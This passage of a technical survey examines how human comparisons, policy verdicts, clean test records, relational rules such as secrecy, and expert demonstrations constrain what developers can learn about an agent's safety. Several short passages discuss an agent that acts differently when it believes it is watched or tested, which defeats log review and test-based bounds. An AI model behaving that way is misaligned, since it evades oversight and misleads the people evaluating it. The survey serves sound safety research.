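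Probabilities can replace long runs. A lottery is a probability distribution over episodes, and Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing the expected returns of all lotteries leaves only the three things listed above undetermined. In the example, people could compare A's certain cost of 1 with a lottery that gives one of B's bad episodes with probability $p$ and a clean episode otherwise. They would be indifferent at $p = 1/2$ if the bad episode has a cost of 2, and at $p = 1/100$ if it has a cost of 100.

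In an environment without chance and with a single starting state, a ranking of episodes is enough to find the best policy, which is the one that produces the top-ranked episode. When chance affects what happens, each policy produces a probability distribution over episodes, and a ranking of episodes is not enough to choose between those distributions.

### Comparing batches of episodes

People see only a sample of episodes from a lottery. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) therefore ask a person which of two batches of $M$ episodes has the higher average reward. Their motivating example is the mirror image of A and B. One action earns $D$ with probability $1/D$ and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the other always earns 1. The risky action is better on average, but if $D$ is greater than 2, it loses most comparisons between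 single episodes.

Batches solve the problem for A and B as well. If B's bad episodes cost 100, one is enough to make a small batch from B worse than a batch from A. A batch of $M$ episodes from B contains at least one bad episode with probability $1-0.9^M$, which first exceeds one half at $M=7$. With batches of seven, A wins about 52% of comparisons. If B's bad episodes cost 2, A wins only when at least four of B's seven are bad, which happens about 0.3% of the time. A few dozen comparisons between batches of seven would distinguish the two cases.

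Rarer harm requires much larger batches. If B did 100,000 units of harm in one episode in 10,000, its average would still be 10, but A would win most comparisons only with batches of at least about 6,900 episodes. Zhang and colleagues prove that batches of order $D^2/\Delta^2$ are always large enough for the best action to win most comparisons. Here $D$ is the highest possible reward for an episode, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action in a state and any other.

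The BSAD algorithm uses these comparisons to choose single actions, working backwards from the last step of the episode. In each state it tries two actions, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and asks a person to compare the two resulting batches. This finds the best action in each state without estimating a reward. The comparisons show which action leads to the better result, as advantages do, but not whether either action is harmful in itself.

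Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a small environment based on their example, with $D=10$. It found the best policy with large batches but ended with a worse one when batches had only two or four episodes. The total number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose as the batches grew, because larger batches make each answer more reliable but also use more episodes.

All of this assumes that people compare averages correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a batch that is not too large should be about as easy as judging a single episode. But a reviewer who judges each batch by its typical episode will prefer B in both cases, however many episodes they read. With thousands of episodes, someone would have to record the harm in each one and have a program calculate the averages.

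### What a limit on average cost reveals

An auditor may judge one agent against a fixed limit instead of comparing two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such limits with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends on each state and action:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

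The average cost of a policy is the cost of each step multiplied by its share and added up. The rule "average cost at most $b$" is therefore

$$c\cdot\mu^\pi = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\mu^\pi(s,a) \le b.$$

If each policy is a point with its shares as coordinates, this rule permits all the points on one side of a flat boundary, which form a half-space. A limit on an error rate has the same form, apart from the discounting, if the state records whether the episode already contains an error and only the first error counts toward the limit. Relational properties such as secrecy generally do not have this form, because they compare runs with each other.

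Not every point belongs to a policy. The time spent in a state has to match how often episodes start there and how often earlier steps lead there. With $\nu_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, this means that for every state

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Suppose an auditor gives a correct verdict on any policy that developers choose to run, and that some policies fall strictly below the limit and others strictly above it. If a different cost $c'$ with a different limit $b'$ leads to the same verdicts, the two boundaries must coincide wherever there are policies. The two linear expressions are then zero in the same places and positive in the same places, so they can differ only by a positive factor $k$:

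$$c'\cdot\mu - b' = k\,(c\cdot\mu - b) \quad\text{for every policy's } \mu.$$

Rearranging gives

$$(c' - kc)\cdot\mu = b' - kb.$$

The right side is a constant, so the difference $c' - kc$ must have the same average under every policy. If every state is reachable, the only differences with this property come from the equations that link the time spent in each state to how episodes reach it. Multiplying the equation for each state by a number $-\Phi(s)$ and adding them all up gives

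$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\big[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a] - \Phi(s)\big] = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)],$$

where $s'$ is now the next state and $s_0$ the starting state. The costs and limits that fit all the verdicts are therefore

$$c'(s,a) = k\,c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a] - \Phi(s), \qquad b' = k\,b - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

This is potential shaping plus a change of scale, with the limit adjusted to match. Without discounting, every policy in the payroll example has the same average cost under both hypotheses, so policy-level labels cannot show which step is harmful.

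The derivation fails for an outright ban. If costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, no policy falls strictly below the limit. Verdicts then show only which policies avoid every harmful step, not how harmful each step is.

Comparisons between policies leave similar ambiguities in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, a positive scale factor and a redistribution of reward among a step's possible outcomes that preserves the step's expected reward. For example, if the mistyped email from earlier bounces half the time, policy labels cannot distinguish 1 unit of harm per delivery from 0.5 units per attempt, but episode totals can.

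The potential can also differ between starting states, because a policy does not choose where its episodes start. Suppose half of the office agent's test tasks come from the legal department and half from sales. One hypothesis is that every legal task causes 2 units of unavoidable harm, and another is that every sales task does. Both add 1 unit to every policy's average, so they lead to the same verdicts. If 90% of tasks in real use are legal, the first hypothesis adds 1.8 units and the second adds 0.2. Policies would rank the same under both, but different policies could meet the limit.

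Developers can still use verdicts to measure how harmful a policy is relative to the limit $b$. Suppose one agent does no harm and another does an unknown average amount $x$. If developers run the harmful agent in a random share $q$ of episodes and the harmless one in the rest, the average harm is $qx$. If the verdict changes from safe to unsafe at $q=0.2$, then $0.2x = b$, so $x = 5b$. Each verdict can halve the range of $q$ in which the change could occur, so ten verdicts narrow it to about 0.001.

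Mapping the whole boundary this way requires a lot of data. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions in each has 4,000 step costs and one limit. Shaping makes 1,000 of these 4,001 numbers irrelevant and scale one more, which leaves 3,000 to determine. At ten verdicts per number, that is about 30,000 verdicts, each requiring many episodes.

Even then, the result may not carry over to another environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under certain conditions, a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour must be known up to a constant to guarantee the right policy for all slightly different transition probabilities and all cost limits. Policy labels from a single environment leave much more than a constant undetermined.

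### How many clean episodes show that harm is rare

If an auditor finds no violations in $n$ independent episodes, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any violation rate above about $3/n$ (more precisely, $\ln 20 / n$). This is why it takes 30,000 clean episodes to show that the office agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A test that allows a few violations needs more episodes, and the auditor must fix the number in advance.

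| Violations found | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Episodes needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted error rate has about a 26% chance of failing the 30,000-episode test. Comparing two agents can take even more episodes. If their true rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, each must run for roughly 180,000 episodes to give the safer one a 95% chance of showing fewer violations.

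A clean record applies only to the policy that produced it, so developers need a new test after further training. Testing many candidates and keeping one that passes weakens the guarantee. If 20 agents all have an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Even a low failure rate matters when an agent runs many episodes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models are used so widely that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards. An agent that only just meets the office limit and runs a million episodes a day will make wrongful sends in about 100 of them.

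Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior is missed when a model answers each request only once. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small language models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed with the number of answers, as Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 answers per request.

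### Estimating rare harm from fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by taking them from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They create it by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, calculated from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. This version $q$ produces harmful answers more often than the original model $p$. Each harmful answer $x_i$ then gets a weight that corrects for this:

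$$\hat P(\text{harm}) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose 10 of 500 answers are harmful and each was 200 times as likely under the unsafe version. They count as $10/200 = 0.05$ harmful answers in 500, which is an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000.

The method, called importance sampling, works badly if the two models differ too much, because a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the unsafe model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If people judged the answers, the number of labels would fall by the same factor.

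The calculation requires the exact probability of each answer under both models, and the steering requires access to the model's weights. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over to the estimate. If the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, most samples will miss that failure and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length first. For an office agent, the calculation would have to multiply the ratios of the two models' probabilities over many steps, and the product can vary enormously.

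*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers even rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each much more common, then multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, if each of five stages has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last, the whole event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The paper also proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work because an underestimate may lead developers to release a dangerous agent.

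### When test episodes differ from use

The bound of $3/n$ holds only for episodes like those in the test. If a share $w$ of real tasks is of a kind that never appears in testing, the error rate in use could be as high as

$$(1-w)\,\frac3n + w.$$

With $w$ at 1%, the error rate in use could be about 1 in 100 even after a test with no errors, which is 100 times the limit. If the test includes every kind of episode, but some are up to $C$ times as common in use as in the test, the bound becomes $3C/n$. For $C=10$, the auditor needs 300,000 clean episodes to meet the limit. If an agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently when it is, no number of clean test episodes limits its error rate in use.

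Small differences between tasks can greatly change the risk of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

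Testing a random sample of wordings works better. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and reliably predicted the risk for the rest. But they split the requests at random, so they did not test the predictions on users who ask for different things.

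Repeating the same task also matters, because models with the same average can fail in very different patterns. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. An evaluator could report about 86%, 97% or 100% for the same models, depending on how they combined the attempts. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use.

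How an agent's failures are spread across tasks can matter as much to a safety verdict as its average failure rate. An office agent that fails 3% of the time on every task has the same error rate as one that always fails on 3% of tasks and never on the others. With four tries per task, the first agent gets through about 89% of tasks without a failure and the second through 97%. Developers may be able to keep the second agent away from the tasks it fails on, but restricting the first agent's tasks would not make it safe, because it can fail on any of them.

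## Properties that show only when runs are compared

The office agent's emails must not depend on a secret, such as an unannounced merger. This rule cannot be expressed through verdicts on single runs, however many verdicts people give, but it can be expressed through verdicts on pairs of runs if the agent never acts at random. If the agent sometimes acts at random, reviewers have to compare how often it sends each email with and without the secret.

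### How many runs prove a violation

The secrecy rule is a hyperproperty, a rule about the whole set of runs an agent can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most $k$ runs are always enough to prove a violation. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, state the definition in a form close to this:

$$T \notin \mathbf{S} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists B \le T,\ |B| \le k:\ \ \forall T' \ge B,\ T' \notin \mathbf{S}.$$

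Here $\mathbf{S}$ is the rule, $T$ is the set of all runs the agent can produce, and $B$ is a set of finite beginnings of runs. $B \le T$ means that every beginning in $B$ continues into some run in $T$. If the agent breaks the rule, a reviewer can therefore prove it with $k$ or fewer beginnings, whatever further runs the agent can produce.

The backup rule is 1-safety, because one deletion proves a violation. The standard secrecy rule, noninterference, is 2-safety. Finkbeiner and colleagues write one version of it as

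$$\forall \pi\, \forall \pi'.\ (\pi \neq_I \pi')\ \mathsf{R}\ (\pi =_O \pi').$$

The formula requires any two runs to have the same outputs visible to outsiders for as long as their inputs visible to outsiders are the same. Two runs of the office agent with the same incoming mail but different outgoing mail break this rule. The formula is in HyperLTL, a language that Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) presented in *A temporal logic of security*. HyperLTL extends LTL, an older language that describes one run at a time, and lets a formula name several runs and compare them.

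For some relational rules, no finite number of runs can prove a violation. Noninference, an example from Koleini and colleagues, requires every run to have a counterpart that looks the same to outsiders but involves no secret. A reviewer who has not found a run's counterpart cannot conclude that none exists.

Chance causes a similar problem. If the agent picks Tuesday or Wednesday by tossing a coin, two runs can differ even though the merger did not affect the choice. The office rule requires only that each email is equally likely with and without the secret, so one pair of different emails doesn't show that the agent broke it. Suppose the agent proposes Tuesday 50% of the time without the merger and 60% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need about 390 runs of each kind. If the agent proposes Tuesday 51% of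 the time with the merger, they need about 39,000 of each.

Developers can reduce the noise by giving both runs the same random numbers. If the emails then match for every secret and every choice of random numbers, the agent does not leak. But a mismatch doesn't prove a leak. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two emails and reverses the result whenever there is a merger. The emails differ in every matched pair, but each is equally likely with or without a merger.

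### Why verdicts on single runs cannot express secrecy

Consider an agent that knows a secret, 0 or 1, and gives one answer, x or y. It has four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Run if the secret is 0 | Run if the secret is 1 | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer x | (0, x) | (1, x) | Yes |
| Always answer y | (0, y) | (1, y) | Yes |
| Answer x for 0 and y for 1 | (0, x) | (1, y) | No |
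| Answer y for 0 and x for 1 | (0, y) | (1, x) | No |

Suppose people label each run good or bad, and a policy passes if all its runs are good. "Always x" can produce the runs (0, x) and (1, x), and "always y" can produce (0, y) and (1, y). For both policies to pass, all four runs must be labeled good. These are the only possible runs, so both leaky policies pass as well. This holds however many labels people give and however careful they are. It also holds for step labels, because each run here is a single step.

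Giving each run a numerical cost does not help. Let $J$ be a policy's expected cost. Each of the four runs appears once among the two acceptable policies and once among the two leaky ones, so for any costs and any probability of the secret,

$$J(\text{always x}) + J(\text{always y}) = J(\text{x for 0, y for 1}) + J(\text{y for 0, x for 1}).$$

If both acceptable policies stay within a limit on expected cost, at least one leaky policy does too, so the limit can rule out at most one of the two codes the agent might use.

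The same table covers equal treatment of groups if the secret is whether an applicant belongs to group A or group B and the answers are "accept" and "reject". Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone both treat the groups equally. Accepting group A and rejecting group B does not, although each of those decisions also occurs under one of the equal policies. If the rule is that changing only the group must never change the decision, one matched pair of applications can show that a deterministic agent breaks it. If the rule is instead that acceptance rates must be equal, reviewers have to estimate those rates from many applications.

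An agent should also behave the same whether or not it believes it is being watched. Suppose an agent checks a recipient's address twice when it believes it is being watched and once when it doesn't, and both procedures are permitted. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in any single log. If the unwatched behaviour were harmful in itself, reviewers could catch it with ordinary labels, but only if they saw runs in which the agent believed it was unwatched.

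### What a single reward can express

The secrecy game also shows a limit on training, because a reward that depends only on the current step cannot favour exactly the two acceptable policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, where either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. They prove that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history.

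The paper's main example for sets of policies is the secrecy game with the verdicts reversed. The agent has two actions in each of two states, and the two acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

A ranking of trajectories can fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent acts twice in a state that never changes, and its designer prefers the runs aa and bb to the runs ab and ba. If $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the returns of aa and bb add up to $(1+\gamma)(r(a)+r(b))$, and so do the returns of ab and ba. The two preferred runs therefore cannot both have higher returns than the other two.

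Whether a reward can capture the labels also depends on whether acceptable policies must all be optimal or only better than the unacceptable ones. Suppose three of the four policies are acceptable, and the unacceptable one takes the second action in both states. If all three must be optimal, no reward works, because any reward that makes them optimal makes the fourth optimal too. If they only have to earn more reward than the fourth, giving the second action a lower reward is enough.

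Abel and colleagues also give a linear programming method that decides whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructs it. The method runs in polynomial time but requires a finite environment that the designer knows exactly. The resulting reward may not transfer to other environments, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

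Sets of acceptable policies often had no suitable reward in experiments on small environments, most with four states and three actions. The experiments used 200 random sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for when a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. Each state must have a list of permitted actions such that the policies in the set are exactly those that take only permitted actions. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition on a grid. Always going left and always going up both qualify, so both actions must be permitted in every cell, but that also permits policies that zigzag between them.

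If the state records the agent's first move, a reward can penalise any later move in another direction, so memory solves the direction problem. It does not solve the secrecy problem, because no record of the current episode shows what the agent would have answered if the secret had been different.

Both problems disappear if developers need only one acceptable policy instead of the whole set. For any deterministic policy, some reward makes it the only optimal one, for example by penalising every other action. The office agent could always propose the first free slot in a public calendar, which reveals nothing about the merger. Rewarding only that policy rules out other harmless ways of scheduling, and the method fails when the policy has to be random. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

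### Risk and several objectives

Training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate usually require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce. They prove that, under this requirement, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum.

This rules out the constrained MDP's aim of maximizing reward while keeping harm below a limit, because a weighted sum always lets enough extra reward make up for extra harm. The exceptions are trivial, such as a limit that every policy meets. The theorem also rules out strict priorities between objectives and judging a policy by its worst score across objectives. Some of these cases, including constrained problems, already have algorithms that handle several objectives directly.

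Suppose the harm of outside emails grows with the square of their number, so one email does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and three do 9. A fixed penalty per email cannot produce these totals. In their result on risk, Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite runs in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. A developer therefore cannot make the worst runs count disproportionately more without changing the ranking.

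The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, and it includes sequences of steps that may be impossible in the actual environment. The result no longer applies if each state can be reached in only one way, or if the state keeps a count. For example, if the state counts outside emails, the reward can penalise the first by 1, the second by 3 and the third by 5, which gives the right totals. When a language model's state is the whole text so far, each state has only one history, so a reward can in principle penalise bad totals as heavily as developers want. Skalse and Abate object that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward may encourage different behaviour elsewhere.

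A similar objection applies to rewards for modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, for instance by penalising every state with no way back. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, because the states with no way back differ between them.

### Several limits restore the secrecy rule

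*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards, each with its own minimum, can express sets of policies that one reward cannot. In Abel and colleagues' two-state example, suppose the second action scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that never uses the second action totals 0 on the first reward, and one that always uses it totals 10. Requiring at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second admits only policies that total between 2 and 8 on the first reward, which are the two that use a different action in each state.

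A similar pair of limits works for the secrecy game. If both secrets are equally likely, score a run +2 for answering y when the secret is 0, −2 for answering y when it is 1, and 0 for answering x. The average score is then

$$P(y \mid 0) - P(y \mid 1),$$

and the agent keeps the secret if this average is neither above nor below zero. In practice developers would allow a small margin on each side.

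People only have to record the secret and the answer in each run, and a program can compare the average scores. Single runs therefore contain enough information to check the rule. Labeling each run as safe or unsafe loses that information, because neither answer is wrong in itself.

Miura proves that when all the policies are deterministic, some set of limits always separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy takes every step exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The set needs at most one limit per unacceptable policy, but there can be a huge number of unacceptable policies. An agent with two actions in each of 20 states has more than a million deterministic policies.

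When policies can be random, it must also be true that no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a mixture of those of acceptable policies. No set of limits could enforce a rule that allowed "always x" and "always y" but banned tossing a coin between them, because the coin toss's occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those of the two allowed policies. The secrecy rule allows coin tosses, so it doesn't have this problem.

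The approach becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. With two secrets and 1,000 possible emails, the program has to compare 999 probabilities, with two limits for each. An agent that writes free text can produce too many emails to list. Developers would have to group them, for example by the meeting day they propose, and would then miss leaks through the choice of words.

### Learning a rule from sets of runs

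People can also judge several runs together. By the definition of k-safety, every violation contains a set of at most $k$ beginnings that proves it. A k-safety rule is therefore identifiable if people can correctly label every set of at most $k$ beginnings as proving a violation or not. Labels on smaller sets may not be enough, as in the secrecy game, where $k=2$.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such rules without seeing every set. It extends a classic method by Dana Angluin for learning automata from a teacher, and it doesn't need to know $k$ in advance:

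1. Start with single runs. Ask the teacher whether particular beginnings prove a violation.
2. Once the answers are complete and consistent enough, build an automaton that detects violations and ask the teacher whether it is correct.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample. If the counterexample contains more runs than the automaton can read at once, switch to sets of that size and keep what the earlier answers showed.
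4. Repeat until the teacher accepts the automaton.

One of their examples also works for the office agent. Suppose every run must start with logging on, and logging must go on and off at the same steps in all runs. The algorithm first learns from single runs that starting with logging off is a violation. The teacher then gives a pair in which one run keeps logging on and the other switches it off at the second step. Each run is fine on its own, so the algorithm moves on to pairs and learns the full rule from them.

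If the smallest complete automaton for the rule has $n$ states, the algorithm proposes at most $n$ automata. Its running time is polynomial in $n$ and in the length of the longest counterexample, but exponential in $k$. If a step in a single run can take ten forms, a step across a pair of runs can take 100, and a step across three runs can take 1,000.

The algorithm is hard to use with human labels mainly because a person would struggle to play the teacher. A reviewer may be able to say whether two logs together reveal a leak, but could hardly judge whether an automaton is right about every possible pair. The guarantee also requires every answer to be correct and every counterexample to have minimal length and no more runs than necessary. A program can play the teacher for some rules already written in HyperLTL. This helps to build an efficient monitor, but not to discover a rule that exists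 only in people's judgement. Finkbeiner and colleagues left the implementation for later work.

Developers could replace the teacher's final check by testing the automaton on random pairs, but finding rare mistakes would then take as many samples as finding rare harms. It is also better to show people pairs made by running the agent twice on the same task and changing only the secret. A thousand logs form 499,500 pairs, but most of them don't help people judge secrecy because the tasks differ.

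### Training agents on a relational rule

When developers can write the rule down, they can also train on it directly. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a HyperLTL formula into a reward that depends on several runs at once. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid. They must stay close together, and the medic must not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula holds if, for every path the firefighter takes, the medic has some path that meets all the requirements.

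HypRL first replaces "some path for the medic" with a function that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's. It then replaces true and false with a number that measures how close the paths are to satisfying the formula. The number is the lowest value at any step if a condition must always hold, and the highest if it must hold eventually. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses this number as its reward and learns one policy for each run named in the formula.

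On a three-by-three grid, the rescue took about 144 steps with HypRL and 787 with a hand-designed reward. On a five-by-five grid, it took about 8,060 steps with HypRL, while the hand-designed reward did not produce a rescue within 10,000 steps.

The results on collisions are less encouraging. Hsu and colleagues also tested HypRL on four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. They compared it with ordinary training and with a shield, a separate safety check that blocks unsafe actions during learning.

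| Map | Steps: ordinary | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: ordinary | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL was the fastest on three maps. On two of those, it had more collisions on average than ordinary training, though the differences are within the reported errors. The shield prevented every collision. A reward for satisfying a formula discourages violations, whereas a shield can block them.

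HypRL also does not learn the formula from human labels. It assumes that the agents can see the full state, and Hsu and colleagues note that it does not yet support agents that each act only on their own observations. This seriously limits its use for secrecy. To check the office agent, developers would run one copy that knows about the merger and one that doesn't, and require both to send the same emails. If each copy could see what the other was doing, they could match their emails during training without learning to ignore the merger. In real use, a single copy has to keep the secret without seeing what a copy that didn't know about the merger would have written.

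## What safe demonstrations reveal about constraints

If an employee does the office agent's job for a month and developers record everything, the recording amounts to a single policy label, "behaviour like this is acceptable". Collecting this label doesn't require anyone to do something unsafe, such as deleting a backup. But because the recording contains no violations, developers can infer what is forbidden only from what the employee could have gained by acting differently.

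### Inferring a ban from forgone reward

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) uses an example with two bridges to show how demonstrations can reveal a constraint. The lower bridge is the quickest way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, so an expert takes the upper one. The developers' training simulator has no lion, but they can still infer that the lower bridge is off limits, because the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

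Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) turns this inference into an algorithm. It usually assumes that developers know the reward and only the constraint is missing. In the version by Anwar and colleagues, the constraint is a set $C$ of forbidden steps, and the expert chooses among the episodes that avoid $C$ with Boltzmann noise:

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C}, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{\tau' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{\beta r(\tau')}.$$

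Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of episode $\tau$. A smaller $Z_C$ makes the demonstrations more likely, so the algorithm searches for high-reward episodes that the expert never produced and forbids steps in them. It cannot forbid a step that the expert took, because the demonstrations would then have probability zero.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the usual algorithm trains an agent under the current constraints, forbids steps that the agent takes but the expert doesn't, and repeats this until the two behave alike.

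Without a further condition, the best fit would forbid everything the expert didn't do. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the number of forbidden steps, so the algorithm searches for the smallest set that explains the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that finding this set exactly is intractable, but that a greedy search can be used instead.

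The preference for few constraints comes from the algorithm rather than the demonstrations, and its mistakes permit unsafe actions. Suppose the employee must neither delete backups nor mail payroll files to outsiders. Mailing the files would have saved time, but deleting backups would have gained nothing, so the smallest set of constraints that explains the employee's behavior forbids only the mailing. An agent that learns only this constraint may delete the backups if a later task rewards it for freeing disk space.

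### Rules that never cost the expert anything

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe every cost function that explains an expert in this minimal sense. They call the collection the feasible cost set. Let $A^r$ be the advantage of a step measured in reward, and let $Q^c$ and $V^c$ be the Q-value and value measured in cost, all under the expert's policy. A cost function is in the set if it meets these conditions:

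| Step | Condition on cost |
|---|---|
| The expert takes it | $Q^c = V^c$ |
| The expert avoids it although it would earn more ($A^r > 0$) | $Q^c > V^c$ |
| The expert avoids it and it would not earn more ($A^r \le 0$) | $Q^c \le V^c$ |

The conditions assume either that the limit on cost is zero or that the expert never acts at random. Yue and colleagues also write the set as a formula:

$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^c(s')],$$

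where $\zeta$ is a nonnegative weight. The terms after the first are potential shaping, with $-V^c$ as the potential. If the limit is zero, they vanish, and the cost is positive only on steps that would have earned the expert more. Its size remains open because $\zeta$ can be any positive number there.

The table's last row reflects the preference for few constraints. Forbidding an unprofitable step would not change a perfectly rational expert's behavior, so no number of demonstrations would reveal the ban.

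If an expert makes Boltzmann errors, demonstrations give some evidence of a constraint even if the expert would rarely break it anyway. With $\beta = 1$, suppose sending a mail without confirmation would earn 5 more reward than waiting. If sending were allowed, the expert would wait only 0.7% of the time, so a single demonstration of waiting multiplies the odds of a ban over no rule by about 150. If sending without confirmation would earn 5 less, the expert would avoid it 99.3% of the time anyway, and it takes about 450 demonstrations to shift the odds by a factor of 20. The rule is identifiable in both cases, but only if the expert's mistakes follow this model.

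The inference also fails if the expert gives up reward for a reason unrelated to safety. An employee may avoid a quick web form because they dislike it, and the algorithm will forbid the form. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) expect the learned constraint to be too strict in such cases.

Even an ideal algorithm may learn all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the harmful states themselves. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that this happens when the expert is suitably noisy or there are enough different tasks. For the racing driver, these states include the position one metre from the wall as well as the crash. The learned set is useful for the same car, but a car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states.

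### Imagined violations

Safe demonstrations can also supply unsafe examples if developers can simulate what the expert might have done instead. Suppose an optimal expert and an alternative start from the same state. If the alternative's reward, plus the most it could still safely collect afterwards, exceeds the expert's total reward, the alternative must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove this in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

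If every step of the alternative were allowed, the expert could have followed it, continued safely, and earned more than it did with its own choice. That would contradict the assumption that the expert was optimal.

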